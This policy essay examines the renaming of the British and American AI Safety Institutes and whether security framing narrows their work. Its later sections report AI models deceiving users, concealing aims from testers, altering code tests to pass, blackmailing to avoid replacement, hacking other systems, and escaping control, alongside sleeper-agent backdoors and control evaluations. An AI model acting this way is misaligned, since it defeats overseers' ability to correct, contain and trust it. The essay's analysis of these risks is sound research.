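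Calling something national security can also put it beyond the reach of those other bodies. In the Biden years the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, set minimum safeguards for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, including notice and a chance to challenge decisions. It exempted national security systems, which the Brennan Center said included everything from domestic intelligence programmes to autonomous weapons. The exemption covered AI that the government uses, not the testing of commercial models, so it doesn't prove that anything similar happened at the institutes. But it does show that an administration that cared about domestic harms still waived its own protections for whatever counted as national security.

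The other reply is that an abolished institute can do no research at all. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that expertise in advanced AI sits in a handful of companies while the government is "playing catch-up" (CNAS, 2025), and closing a public laboratory would make that worse. But someone who cares mainly about bias gains little from keeping open an institute that may not work on it. Under the same invented figures as before, an institute with the security frame has a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 20% chance of later recovering the lost work. The chance of ending up with any bias research is then 18%, against 50% for an institute that keeps its old name and has an even chance of surviving. The chance of recovery would have to exceed about 56% for the security frame to give bias research better odds.

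The 50% is probably too generous for the United States. An administration that associated bias research with censorship could have stopped the research without changing the institute's name. Carvao (2025) described the American renaming as a turn from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and competitiveness, and hardly mentioned security. If he is right, a general change in politics ended the bias work, rather than security framing. It is harder to defend security framing this way in Britain, where the government said it still wanted work on bias but wanted it done elsewhere. Pointing to a programme of innovation grants therefore doesn't fully answer Birtwistle's question about whether there was a plan.

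### Harm without an adversary

*AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, on the day of the British announcement, made a different complaint. It said people could debate the merits of addressing bias, but it objected to the institute's narrower scope. It distinguished safety from security much as Lin and colleagues do, by whether there is an attacker, and concluded from the British list of priorities that the institute would confine itself to harms with "a clear perpetrator". It compared this to worrying only about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is sound.

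The group feared what would happen if AI models failed to perform as expected after people had delegated decisions to them in water management, electricity grids, financial markets and war. It also mentioned that AI systems had already shown strategic deception and resistance to being shut down. The article treats these two separate dangers as one, though neither involves a criminal or a foreign state. The first is an accident, such as a model misreading a sensor and shutting off the water, and the second is misalignment, such as a model deceiving its operators to stay running.

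Accidents can be hard to detect even when someone is looking for them. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told the Associated Press that the usual way to test an agent (an AI system that carries out many steps by itself) on booking a flight was to check at the end whether it had booked the right one. The agent could pass even if it had made "a huge mistake" along the way. He said nobody had a standard process for checking the steps. An institute focused on terrorist threats has no particular reason to develop one.

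The group's complaint was too pessimistic about Britain in February 2025, since Kyle said in Munich on the same day that losing control of advanced systems must be avoided at all costs. It better fitted the American text, which came out four months later and did not mention loss of control. The focus on perpetrators has since spread in Washington. In November 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to make sure that AI is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as quoted in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). One exception is the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, under which auditors are to check whether systems work as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

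People who think security framing preserved the work reply that misuse tests build skills that misalignment tests need. To find out whether a model could help a criminal break into a company's network, testers have to build a realistic network, give the model suitable tools and get its best performance. They can later use the same network to see whether the model breaks in without being asked. They also learn to read long records of what a model did, which would help with Kapoor's problem.

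A misuse test checks whether a model can do something, and one success shows that it can. A misalignment test may instead check whether a model is hiding an aim, and success is then much harder to define. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, point out that a model that conceals such an aim during testing leaves the same record as a model without one.

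Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how serious this is. Let H be the hypothesis that a model has a hidden aim, and let E be a clean test record:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

If a model conceals its aim perfectly, a clean test record is equally likely whether or not it has that aim, so a tester who began with a 5% suspicion should still have a 5% suspicion after a hundred clean tests. Real models conceal things imperfectly, so tests provide some evidence, but they provide less as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them.

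Seth and Sankarapu also want testers to look inside the model. They cite work with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Independent testers mostly lack the access this requires. So a team that spends years on excellent misuse testing will gain many useful skills but may still lack the access to use them to look for hidden aims.

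Seth and Sankarapu classify bias as something that ordinary behavioural tests can measure adequately. The British government therefore excluded a topic that its testers were well equipped to study.

### How a name becomes a mandate

The Center for AI Policy conceded that an institute can change its name without changing its work. It told American policymakers that copying the British name would be "fine" so long as their institute kept working against both misuse and technical faults. A new name narrows the work only if it leads people to make further decisions. Those decisions can be described, but the evidence for them is uneven, and much of it concerns government in general.

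Security framing probably narrows the work most through hiring. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top federal salary at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry pays. At that salary, the centre's whole budget would cover only about forty people. A manager with so few posts and instructions to examine cyber and biological threats will sensibly hire hackers and biologists. When someone later proposes a study of discrimination or of models that fail under pressure, nobody on staff will know how to do it or have a reason to argue for it.

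The shortage of expertise is worst for failures that involve no attacker. CNAS (2026) noted that the government lacks the laboratories' expertise in failures peculiar to AI, such as sycophancy, in which a model shifts its answers to please the user. Intelligence agencies can lend an institute people who understand nerve agents, but few who understand why a model becomes sycophantic.

Security framing can also narrow the choice of tests. Once a team has a good set of questions about pathogens, it will run them on every new model, because the comparison with last year's model is often the most interesting result. Developers learn to expect those tests and prepare for them. Seth and Sankarapu describe a similar loop in regulation, where once governments have accepted one kind of test as evidence, the next set of rules is likely to require the same kind. They point to haste to deploy, competition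 between countries, and a preference for whatever is easy to measure as pressures behind it. They present the loop as a reasonable expectation, not a proven cause, and that is also about the right level of confidence to have in the loop at the institutes.

Whoever receives a report usually suggests the topic of the next one, and an official responsible for national security will mostly suggest threats. In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think closeness to the president could also bring the centre more prominence and money. It may, but the money would probably be tied to particular topics.

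The departments that use the results have a similar effect. Besides its defence and intelligence partners, the American centre is supposed to work with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control office, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. A department that would defend an institute against closure, as supporters of security framing hope, will also object if the institute moves some of its biologists to other work, so an institute probably can't have the protection without the interference.

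No statute fixes the remit of either body, however, so a new minister could change it as easily as Kyle and Lutnick did, and put bias or loss of control back on the list with a letter. Rebuilding the staff, test sets and partnerships to match would take years. If Congress made the American centre permanent, as some supporters want, but copied the June 2025 tasks into law without adding to them, a commerce secretary could lose the power to widen the remit by letter.

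None of these steps is inevitable. A director who disliked the narrowing could hire one or two people with wider interests and give them time to pursue those interests. The only way to tell whether any director did this is to look at the record of what the institutes worked on.

### Whether the standard of safety falls

The critics discussed so far accept that the institutes do their remaining work properly. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) do not accept this about military AI. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their reasons come from safety engineering, an older field than AI safety. They use "safety" as engineers of reactors and aircraft do, so a system is safe if it doesn't harm people, the environment or important assets beyond a level society has agreed to tolerate.

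Somebody therefore has to choose the level. Khlaaf and West take their account of how to do this from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. Risk tolerance, in their account, is how much risk a society will put up with. A risk threshold turns this into a line: above it someone has to act, and below it people may accept the risk. For nuclear power Starr suggested an upper limit of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year and a design target of 10⁻⁸. In a country of 70 million people the upper limit would allow 7,000 deaths a year, and the target less than one. (The passage they quote gives the target as 0.1 deaths per million people, but 10⁻⁸ works out at 0.01.)

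Starr also distinguished between measuring harm by the chance of an event that kills many people at once and measuring it by the yearly risk to a single person. By the second measure, disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each, although the total number of days is the same. Starr thought autocracies and armies rely too heavily on the first measure because they want to preserve the regime, while democracies mix the two. He also thought that in a democracy the technical expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and that elected officials and regulators decide how much to accept.

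Engineers then design to the threshold. One common scale is the safety integrity level, which says how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it:

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Factor by which it cuts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

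If pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year, and the public will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the relief valve may fail at most once in 5,000 uses, or 0.02% of the time, which is level 3. Finally, the engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that this tank, in this plant, meets the threshold. They also have to reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

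Khlaaf and West use "safety revisionism" to mean the replacement of these methods and words with vaguer ones that make it easier to put AI into military use. A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets a target somebody else has set, but they complain that Google DeepMind's safety framework expects the safety case to produce the target. Other proposals would show that a model does not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the phrase or attaching a number to it. "Red-teaming" used to mean staging an attack to see whether an organisation could detect it and respond, but in AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful answers. Khlaaf and West also object to general capability tests, pointing out that aviation authorities approve a particular design for a particular use and that no one certifies vehicles in general.

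Khlaaf and West blame AI companies and "AI safety" organisations for this far more than they blame ministers. They think talk of alignment and hypothetical capabilities separated the word "safety" from the idea of reliable machinery, which let Vance dismiss safety as hand-wringing while praising reliable power plants. People who regret the loss of the AI Safety Institutes can't simply claim Khlaaf and West as allies, because the two criticise the methods those institutes were using.

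In their argument, national security is the excuse. They say its advocates reason roughly that America is in an arms race with China, that a country wins it by adopting AI rapidly, and that waiting would therefore do more harm than some failures would. Since no legislature has set a tolerable level of failure for AI, the companies that sell it choose one. In the AI Now Institute's summary of the paper, Khlaaf said that this puts "life-or-death decisions in the hands of those with little public accountability".

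They have two good replies to the arms-race argument. First, Starr worked out his strict thresholds during an actual nuclear arms race, so competition with a rival power evidently doesn't force anyone to abandon them. Second, unreliable AI is itself bad for security. Military systems built on commercial models inherit the weaknesses of those models and their suppliers, which an enemy can exploit. They quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use.

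Khlaaf and West have thinner evidence that standards have actually fallen. They describe a Pentagon task force that was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models and ended with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite Israel's use of AI in Gaza, including an algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone signals but didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without one. These cases are disturbing, but nobody had set a threshold for AI in them, so "lowered" can only mean lower than for reactors and aircraft, not lower than before. For the arms-race reasoning, they rely largely on opinion articles by its advocates, which can't show why a particular official approved a particular system.

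More recent testimony supports this argument. Guariglia (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in June that the Pentagon was deploying AI models without the rigorous testing and trial periods of previous administrations. But another part of the argument is now weaker. In April 2025 Khlaaf and West called the idea of AI systems acting on their own "speculative". By the autumn of 2026, as the Hindustan Times noted, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Testing for that kind of behaviour no longer looks like a distraction from real hazards.

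### From military systems to testing institutes

Even if Khlaaf and West are entirely right about the armed forces, it doesn't follow that security framing has lowered standards at AISI or the American centre, which don't deploy weapons or run infrastructure. Their paper connects the two by claiming that military standards can set precedents for civilian ones, and vice versa. The only reference it gives for this is a 2018 conference presentation, *NATO use of civil standards*, whose title suggests that it was mainly about how civilian standards influence military ones. Even if the claim is correct, it concerns equipment in places such as power stations and border posts, not bodies that test models for dangerous abilities.

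If capability testing is a lower standard, the British and American institutes both adopted it before they were renamed, which also makes it harder to blame the security framing. Khlaaf and West mention the British institute as an example of the capability testing they criticise, and they cite two of its documents. One is the announcement of February 2025, but the other is a post about safety cases from August 2024, when the institute still had "Safety" in its name. The American institute had tested Claude and o1 for dangerous capabilities before its renaming.

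A security standard may not be lower than a safety standard when the danger is misuse. Safety integrity levels suit equipment that fails at random, but attackers don't behave at random. One failure in 10,000 uses is excellent for a valve but poor for a safeguard, because someone with a script could make 10,000 independent attempts and have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000). Testers who want to know whether a determined person can extract a recipe for a pathogen therefore have reason to try everything they can think of and report the worst result. Khlaaf and West could fairly answer that somebody still has to say how much effort an attacker should need, and that no public body has done so.

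People who favour closer ties with defence could use Khlaaf and West's argument for their own side, because the tradition the two want to protect is partly military. Khlaaf and West cite a long-standing Pentagon standard under which engineers eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest. Defence scientists who work with an institute might teach its staff to write down exactly what a model is for and how often it may fail. This depends on defence departments still following their own standards, and Guariglia says the Pentagon is not.

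The military problem could reach the institutes in one fairly direct way. A department in a hurry might take a report that a model gives little help with bioweapons as evidence that the model is reliable enough to use in an operations room, which the testers would not have assessed. The British founders guarded against this in 2023 by saying that the institute would not certify any system as safe. Lutnick's promise that the American centre would keep commercial systems "secure to our national security standards" sounds much more like a certificate, and he did not say what the standards were.

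## The case for counting misalignment as a security risk

Some people accept the security frame and argue that it should include misalignment. They consider a model that acts against its operators a security threat, whether or not a foreign state or a criminal made it do so. An institute told to protect the nation would then have to study misalignment, and advocates of that work wouldn't first need to make the word "safety" politically acceptable again.

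The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, has come close to this position. In October 2025 Ken McCallum listed "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control" among potential future risks, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. MI5 mostly deals with people who mean harm, but McCallum said it would be reckless to ignore the harm AI could cause, even though it might never "mean" any.

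### The argument to defence agencies

*Off Target*, a CNAS working paper from March 2026, makes the argument at length for readers in defence and intelligence. In January, the Pentagon had adopted a strategy holding that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS called the urgency appropriate, but argued that models would soon be capable enough for most military work and that a lack of trust would then limit their use.

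The paper separates adversarial compromise from misalignment by the source of the fault. In a compromise, someone tampers with the model, for instance by planting a back door (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off). Misalignment can arise in ordinary training without tampering, for instance through specification gaming, in which a system finds a shortcut to a high score. A robotic arm trained to grasp objects, using ratings from people watching through a camera, learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping. Misalignment can also arise through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns something that merely accompanied the right answer in training. An agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of an obstacle course kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin.

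CNAS says that many of the same detection and mitigation tools work for compromised and misaligned models, partly because the two may behave alike. Its most useful example is an experiment in which Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. The researchers planted that behaviour deliberately, but a model that had developed a hidden aim by itself could presumably pass the same evaluations. Knowing how a developer trained a model would help in either case. The American centre already had orders to look for back doors in foreign models, so looking for misalignment too would take fairly little extra work.

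Unreliability and misalignment differ most in the effect of greater capability, which usually makes an unreliable system safer but may make a misaligned one more dangerous. CNAS gives the example of a targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets and gets better at finding them as it improves.

A small model, the author's own illustration, shows when this happens. Suppose a system achieves whatever it is aiming at with probability c, and its aim differs from its operators' aim in a share m of cases. Count a success at the right aim as a gain of 1, a success at the wrong aim as a loss of h, and a failure as nothing. The expected value is then:

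c[(1 − m) − mh]

Raising an AI's capability helps only while m < 1/(1 + h), where m is the share of cases in which its aims differ from the intended ones, and h is the harm from hitting a wrong target divided by the good from hitting a right one. If h is 20, extra capability makes things worse once the aims differ in more than one case in 21.

This assumes that m stays the same as c rises, and the evidence on that is mixed. CNAS reports that some 2025 models given a lot of reward-based training cheated more, but that later OpenAI and Anthropic models were both more capable and better behaved. It therefore claims only that misalignment "may" grow worse with capability. Its evidence on testing is more worrying. In some misalignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed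 the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with that awareness, the model behaved worse.

CNAS asks defence and intelligence agencies to treat alignment as a separate problem from general reliability when they buy, test and deploy models. It wants them to hire people who know the research and to test models in realistic copies of military systems. It also recommends "control evaluations", in which a red team gets the powers a hostile model would have, such as reading email or editing code, and tries to do damage without setting off the safeguards. CNAS suggests buying from at least two independent developers so that one flawed model isn't used everywhere. It also wants government research agencies to fund alignment science that companies neglect, and asks the American centre to include alignment, deception and covert communication in its work.

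One piece of its advice shows why the agencies would need specialists. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and testers sometimes find a plan to deceive in it. An agency that rejected every such model would encourage developers to train models not to write these plans down, which might hide the deception without stopping it.

### Whether an AI system can be a threat

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), published in May, asks whether a model can itself be the adversary. The federation (FAS), a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, puts the question in terms familiar to security officials:

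- Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence
- Threat = Intent × Capability

Taken literally, these formulas assign accidents zero risk, however bad the consequences, because if nobody intends harm, intent is zero, and so are threat and risk. CNAS describes how, in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three allied servicemen. Nobody on the American side meant to kill an ally, so the calculated risk would be zero. FAS warns that the formula is only a rule of thumb, since its terms affect one another.

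An official who wants to keep the formula can call misalignment a vulnerability, meaning a weakness in human oversight, but a vulnerability only matters in the formula if a threat can exploit it. Alternatively, the official can count the model as a threat actor. FAS thinks the distinction between vulnerability and threat may become less clear for very autonomous systems, because weak oversight could let a system escape human control and become a threat itself.

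FAS uses the idea of convergent instrumental goals to explain how a machine could come to act like an adversary. Systems with very different final aims may settle on the same intermediate steps because those steps help with almost any aim. A model pursuing any task, for example, has a reason to avoid being switched off. FAS attributes this concern to one camp, which expects AI to become an autonomous power, and notes that people who regard AI as a normal technology still see humans as the main source of threat. It calls the experimental evidence early and limited. Critics object that many experiments use artificial settings or prompts that invite scheming, and that scheming under such conditions doesn't show that a model would scheme in ordinary use. One of the critical papers FAS cites came from the British institute.

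In January 2026 the American centre published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked for advice on three kinds of risk. The first two were adversarial attacks and deliberately planted back doors. The third was that "uncompromised models" might still threaten "confidentiality, availability, or integrity", for example by pursuing misaligned objectives. Those are the traditional concerns of information security: keeping secrets, keeping systems running, and keeping data free of improper changes. Under this wording, misalignment counts as a security risk if it can damage a computer system, regardless of the model's intent. Lutnick's statement seven months earlier had not mentioned misalignment.

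The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on catastrophic risks, replied by citing research on models that resist shutdown and telling officials that solving such problems would make businesses readier to adopt AI agents. The institute also funded the FAS report, and Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supported the CNAS paper. Both think tanks say their conclusions are their own. But their two documents are better evidence that people close to the safety movement are making this argument than that security officials accept it. McCallum's speech and the American centre's notice are stronger evidence of official acceptance.

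### A stolen model

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of an unreleased American model, the numbers produced by training that make it work, the case would easily fit the security frame because there would be a thief, a victim and stolen property. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) had 14 people from industry, government and civil society score possible projects. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets scored highest for importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, though this priority would not obviously bring the company customers.

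Some defences against theft also work against misalignment. Hardware that stops a spy from copying the weights also makes it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers, which CNAS calls self-exfiltration. CNAS singles this out because it may be impossible to reverse, since the operators can no longer easily modify the model or turn it off. An institute that worked only on theft would therefore help with loss of control, but it would learn nothing about what a model might try to do while still confined to its operators' computers.

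### A model that breaks out of a test

By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported intrusions by their agents. When a model under test gets into another company's systems, that company faces a break-in like any other. Its staff trace the intruder, fix the vulnerability and warn others, and they can do most of this without knowing whether the intruder was human.

The developer's position is odder because the intruder is its own product and nobody ordered the attack. The security frame has to be widened to treat the model as a disloyal insider, but security specialists had already widened it much of the way. Gekker and colleagues define AI security to include containing "potentially malicious AI agents". In their experts' scores, work on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The American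 centre's notice also fits an attack on outsiders, since it covers agents that change things beyond themselves.

The security frame also affects the remedy. A security engineer will repair the sealed test environment and apply least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access it needs. Both fixes are sensible, but neither explains why the model went through the gap. If its training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any available means, a more capable successor will probably find another gap. An institute that classifies the incident as a containment failure may never investigate the training.

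### A model that misleads its users

The hardest case for the security frame is a model that deceives its users without any attack or break-in. According to CNAS, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations representative of real use and found that it sometimes told users things its own reasoning contradicted. It knowingly made up facts and citations and claimed to have done things it hadn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered code tests so that the code appeared to work, even when users had told it not to.

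The American centre's wording covers part of this. Altering a test arguably damages the integrity of a software project, so the Claude example fits on a generous reading, but a made-up citation in a chat window changes no data. The centre also told respondents that it did not want material on chatbots that don't act autonomously, unless the material bore directly on the security of agents. Least privilege doesn't help either, because the model misleads people through its answers, which it has to be able to give.

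Under CNAS's approach, whether a model's deception counts as a national security problem depends on the user's job. Misleading an intelligence analyst about a source counts, but misleading a patient about a dose does not, even if the flaw is identical. An institute could justify testing for deception in general by arguing that a model that deceives patients may also deceive analysts. This would protect patients indirectly and seems a reasonable use of the security budget. It would work less well for failures that mostly occur in private life, such as a companion chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager to keep him talking.

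### The security practitioners' objection

Many people in cybersecurity would rather keep the existing meaning of "security". According to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published just after the British renaming, experts agreed that AI security means protecting models from external threats such as hacks, data breaches and poisoned training data. If the term also covers a model's own aims, it becomes less useful to an engineer deciding what to protect and from whom. The two problems also require different skills. Someone good at stopping prompt injection may know very little about why reward-based training produces cheating.

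The agreement that Axios described was less firm than it sounds. Gekker and colleagues say the meaning of "AI security" has "shifted dramatically" in a decade. The term first referred to inputs designed to fool image classifiers, and now includes theft of weights, AI-assisted hacking and the control of rogue agents. They list a standard vocabulary among their ten most cost-effective projects, which suggests that the field doesn't yet have one. Even people who want a strict separation between safety and security find it hard to maintain. *For Policy's Sake*, a 2025 forum post arguing that regulators should keep the two apart, defines security by whether "someone" can intentionally exploit a system, but its examples include stopping agents from copying themselves out, which fits the definition only if the agent counts as "someone".

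The replies to the American centre's notice also suggest that practitioners will accept some extension. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) found that the most common request, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was to add guidance on agents to existing security frameworks rather than build a new regime. NIST's own *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reported wide agreement that cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Adapting them would suit the model that breaks out of a test, because permissions and monitoring are familiar tools. But it gives practitioners no particular reason to take on the model that lies to its users, and their objection to including that case seems right.

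### The critics' objection

This compromise offers little to people who objected to the loss of work on domestic harms. CNAS notes that it uses "alignment" in the narrow sense of pursuing intended goals, not the broader sense that includes the ethics of AI's effects on society. If a bank's model rejects too many applicants from one ethnic group and the bank is content with that, the model isn't misaligned in the narrow sense. One could argue that the model is misaligned if its developer wanted it to be fair, since it would then have learned the wrong lesson from its data, like the agent that ran to the right. But a defence agency would have little reason to pay for research on that problem.

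An aligned model serves its operator, who may not have the public's interests at heart. CNAS acknowledges that national security work will require models capable of "secrecy, deception, and rule breaking" when authorised. A model that deceived the public on its operator's orders would pass a test of this kind of alignment. CNAS also says alignment will let agencies give models broader access to data and command systems. Critics of military AI such as Khlaaf and West could fairly say that this uses safety research to speed up the deployments they want to slow down.

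Critics also expect secrecy, and counting misalignment as a security risk gives officials some new reasons for it. A detailed account of how a model evades its monitors might help an enemy who uses the same model. CNAS also cites evidence that researchers' writing about misalignment can make models behave worse if it gets into their training data. It recommends filtering the data, but a cautious official might prefer not to publish.

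That would be a serious loss, because outsiders have already improved this research by criticising it. CNAS describes an Anthropic experiment in which leading models, when threatened with replacement, regularly blackmailed a fictional executive over an affair. Anthropic published the scenarios, people complained that they were unrealistic, and so CNAS treats the results with caution. A classified version might have reached a minister without those complaints. But secrecy isn't inevitable, as the American centre asked its questions about misaligned agents in public and promised to post all relevant replies unredacted.

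## What kept the institutes alive

The American institute came closest to closing in February 2025, when it still had "Safety" in its name. The danger had mostly passed by early March, and Lutnick did not announce the new name until June, so the new name can't have saved the institute, although the arguments behind it may have helped. It is hard to find anyone who threatened Britain's institute.

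### The American sequence

*NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (Axios, 19 February 2025) reported that NIST planned to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its programme to build up the American chip industry. The AI Safety Institute was vulnerable because its director had left earlier that month and the administration had not taken its staff to the Paris summit.

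NIST then dismissed 73 probationary employees in the first week of March, about 15% of the number it had planned to. Of these, 42 worked in the chip offices, and none were technical staff. Axios (2025) reported on 4 March that the AI institute had so far escaped because of pushback in Congress, general support from the technology industry, and its staff's technical expertise. This list comes from a short newsletter item, not from whoever made the decision, so it may be incomplete. But it doesn't include national security, and nobody had yet announced a new name for the institute.

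The staff's expertise probably deserves more credit than it usually gets. If officials were sparing technical employees across the whole agency, the rule that protected people who test language models would also have protected people who calibrate thermometers. An institute with the same name but more policy advisers might have fared worse.

Elon Musk may also have had a reason to leave the institute alone. He was leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team behind the dismissals, and his AI company, xAI, had a testing agreement with the institute. Some former officials and industry watchers told Axios that this was a good sign for the institute. But there is no evidence that Musk intervened.

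Advocates outside the institute were already making the security argument. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) quoted three advocates the day after the news broke, two of whom appealed to national security or rivalry with China. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks, and Brad Carson called the cuts "a gift to China". The third, Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive. If members of Congress used the same arguments in private, security framing may have helped in February after all, but the argument would have come from outside the institute, whose name and duties had not changed.

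Meyer also pointed out that gutting the institute didn't fit what Lutnick had said at his confirmation hearing three weeks earlier. Lutnick had praised NIST's AI scientists and said he wanted "light-touch" standards that the rest of the world would follow, as it had in cybersecurity. He evidently wanted the staff to work on standards before anyone rewrote their job description.

The draft name that Axios reported in late May, "Center for AI Safety and Leadership", is further evidence that the label alone didn't keep the institute alive. By then the administration apparently meant to keep the institute and was still choosing its name. Senior officials may have refused to accept the word "Safety", in which case keeping it would have carried some risk. But the words that replaced "Safety and Leadership" were "Standards and Innovation", which don't mention security either.

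### Who wanted the American centre to survive

Industry's wish for a single government contact is probably the best rival explanation. Without one, a developer could face separate requests from the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy and from the intelligence agencies, each with its own forms and its own ideas about what to test. This explanation fits the whole period. Companies supported the institute before Trump took office, Axios credited their support in March 2025, and Lutnick put service to industry first in June. By August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press.

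Companies also have reason to want a federal centre because it is easier to argue against fifty sets of state rules when a federal office is doing something about the risks. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had tried to put the institute into law in 2024, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a "Great American AI Act". According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would give the centre a basis in law and stop states from regulating the development of frontier models. Someone who cares mostly about blocking state laws could therefore want the centre to survive without caring much about its test results.

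The centre also kept support from both parties after it was renamed. In February 2026 two Democratic and two Republican senators reintroduced a bill to make it permanent, as MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reported. An earlier version had cleared a Senate committee in 2024, before anyone had to adapt it to the Trump administration. The 2026 bill called for safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats, but its Democratic sponsor, Maria Cantwell, presented it as a way to lead in "AI-driven innovation and competitiveness".

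Obernolte's argument for keeping the centre hardly depended on security. At a hearing in January 2026, he said it had performed "many of the same functions" under both administrations, and that it was unhealthy for each new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". He wanted the centre's evaluations to supply tools for the regulators of particular industries. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that Congress should make the centre permanent, but said it should concentrate on standards because NIST was good at them. Both men's remarks are in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. If the security framing had been essential to the White House's support, one would expect Kratsios to have used it at the hearing.

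Rivalry with China is harder to separate from security framing, since it supplies half of the argument. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and reported on what they might mean for national security. That kind of report wins support in Washington. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), House members requesting money for fiscal 2027 also wrote about "maintaining the United States' edge". But an edge over China can be commercial as well as military, and the members listed security as only one of several kinds of work, alongside others such as interpretability (the study of how models work inside).

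The centre also costs very little. Green-Lowe called the savings from closing it "trivial", and its $10 million in funding is about half of one per cent of NIST's budget. This may explain why no budget official made a determined effort to close it, but it can't explain much more, because DOGE and the departments it worked with cut many cheap programmes in 2025.

The framing may still have helped after June. The institute might have survived DOGE and then lost its staff and money a year later if Lutnick had still associated it with Biden. On the rough figures in the earlier illustrative model, even if the new description made survival certain from June onwards, accepting it was worthwhile only if the institute's chance of surviving without it was below 68%. Given the draft name and the support in both parties, the real chance was probably higher, though nobody can measure it.

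### Whether Britain's institute was ever at risk

Nothing in the British budget suggests that anyone considered closing the institute in 2025. In the autumn after Labour took office, Kyle told a parliamentary committee that his department's research budget would rise by 8.5% in real terms, according to evidence published by UK Parliament. In January, a month before renaming the institute, the government promised to keep funding it. In the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, the government gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

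The new name did not bring in more money at first either. The institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and would get £60 million in each of the next four years, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025). That is a cut of about 9% before inflation. With inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million planned for 2029/30 would be worth about £56.5 million in 2026/27 money. The department described this as enough "to maintain current operations". It planned to raise the budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science, from £184 million to £400 million, and its overall research budget was due to grow in real terms. Eight months after becoming a security body, the institute had a secure budget but a slightly worse settlement than most others on the department's list.

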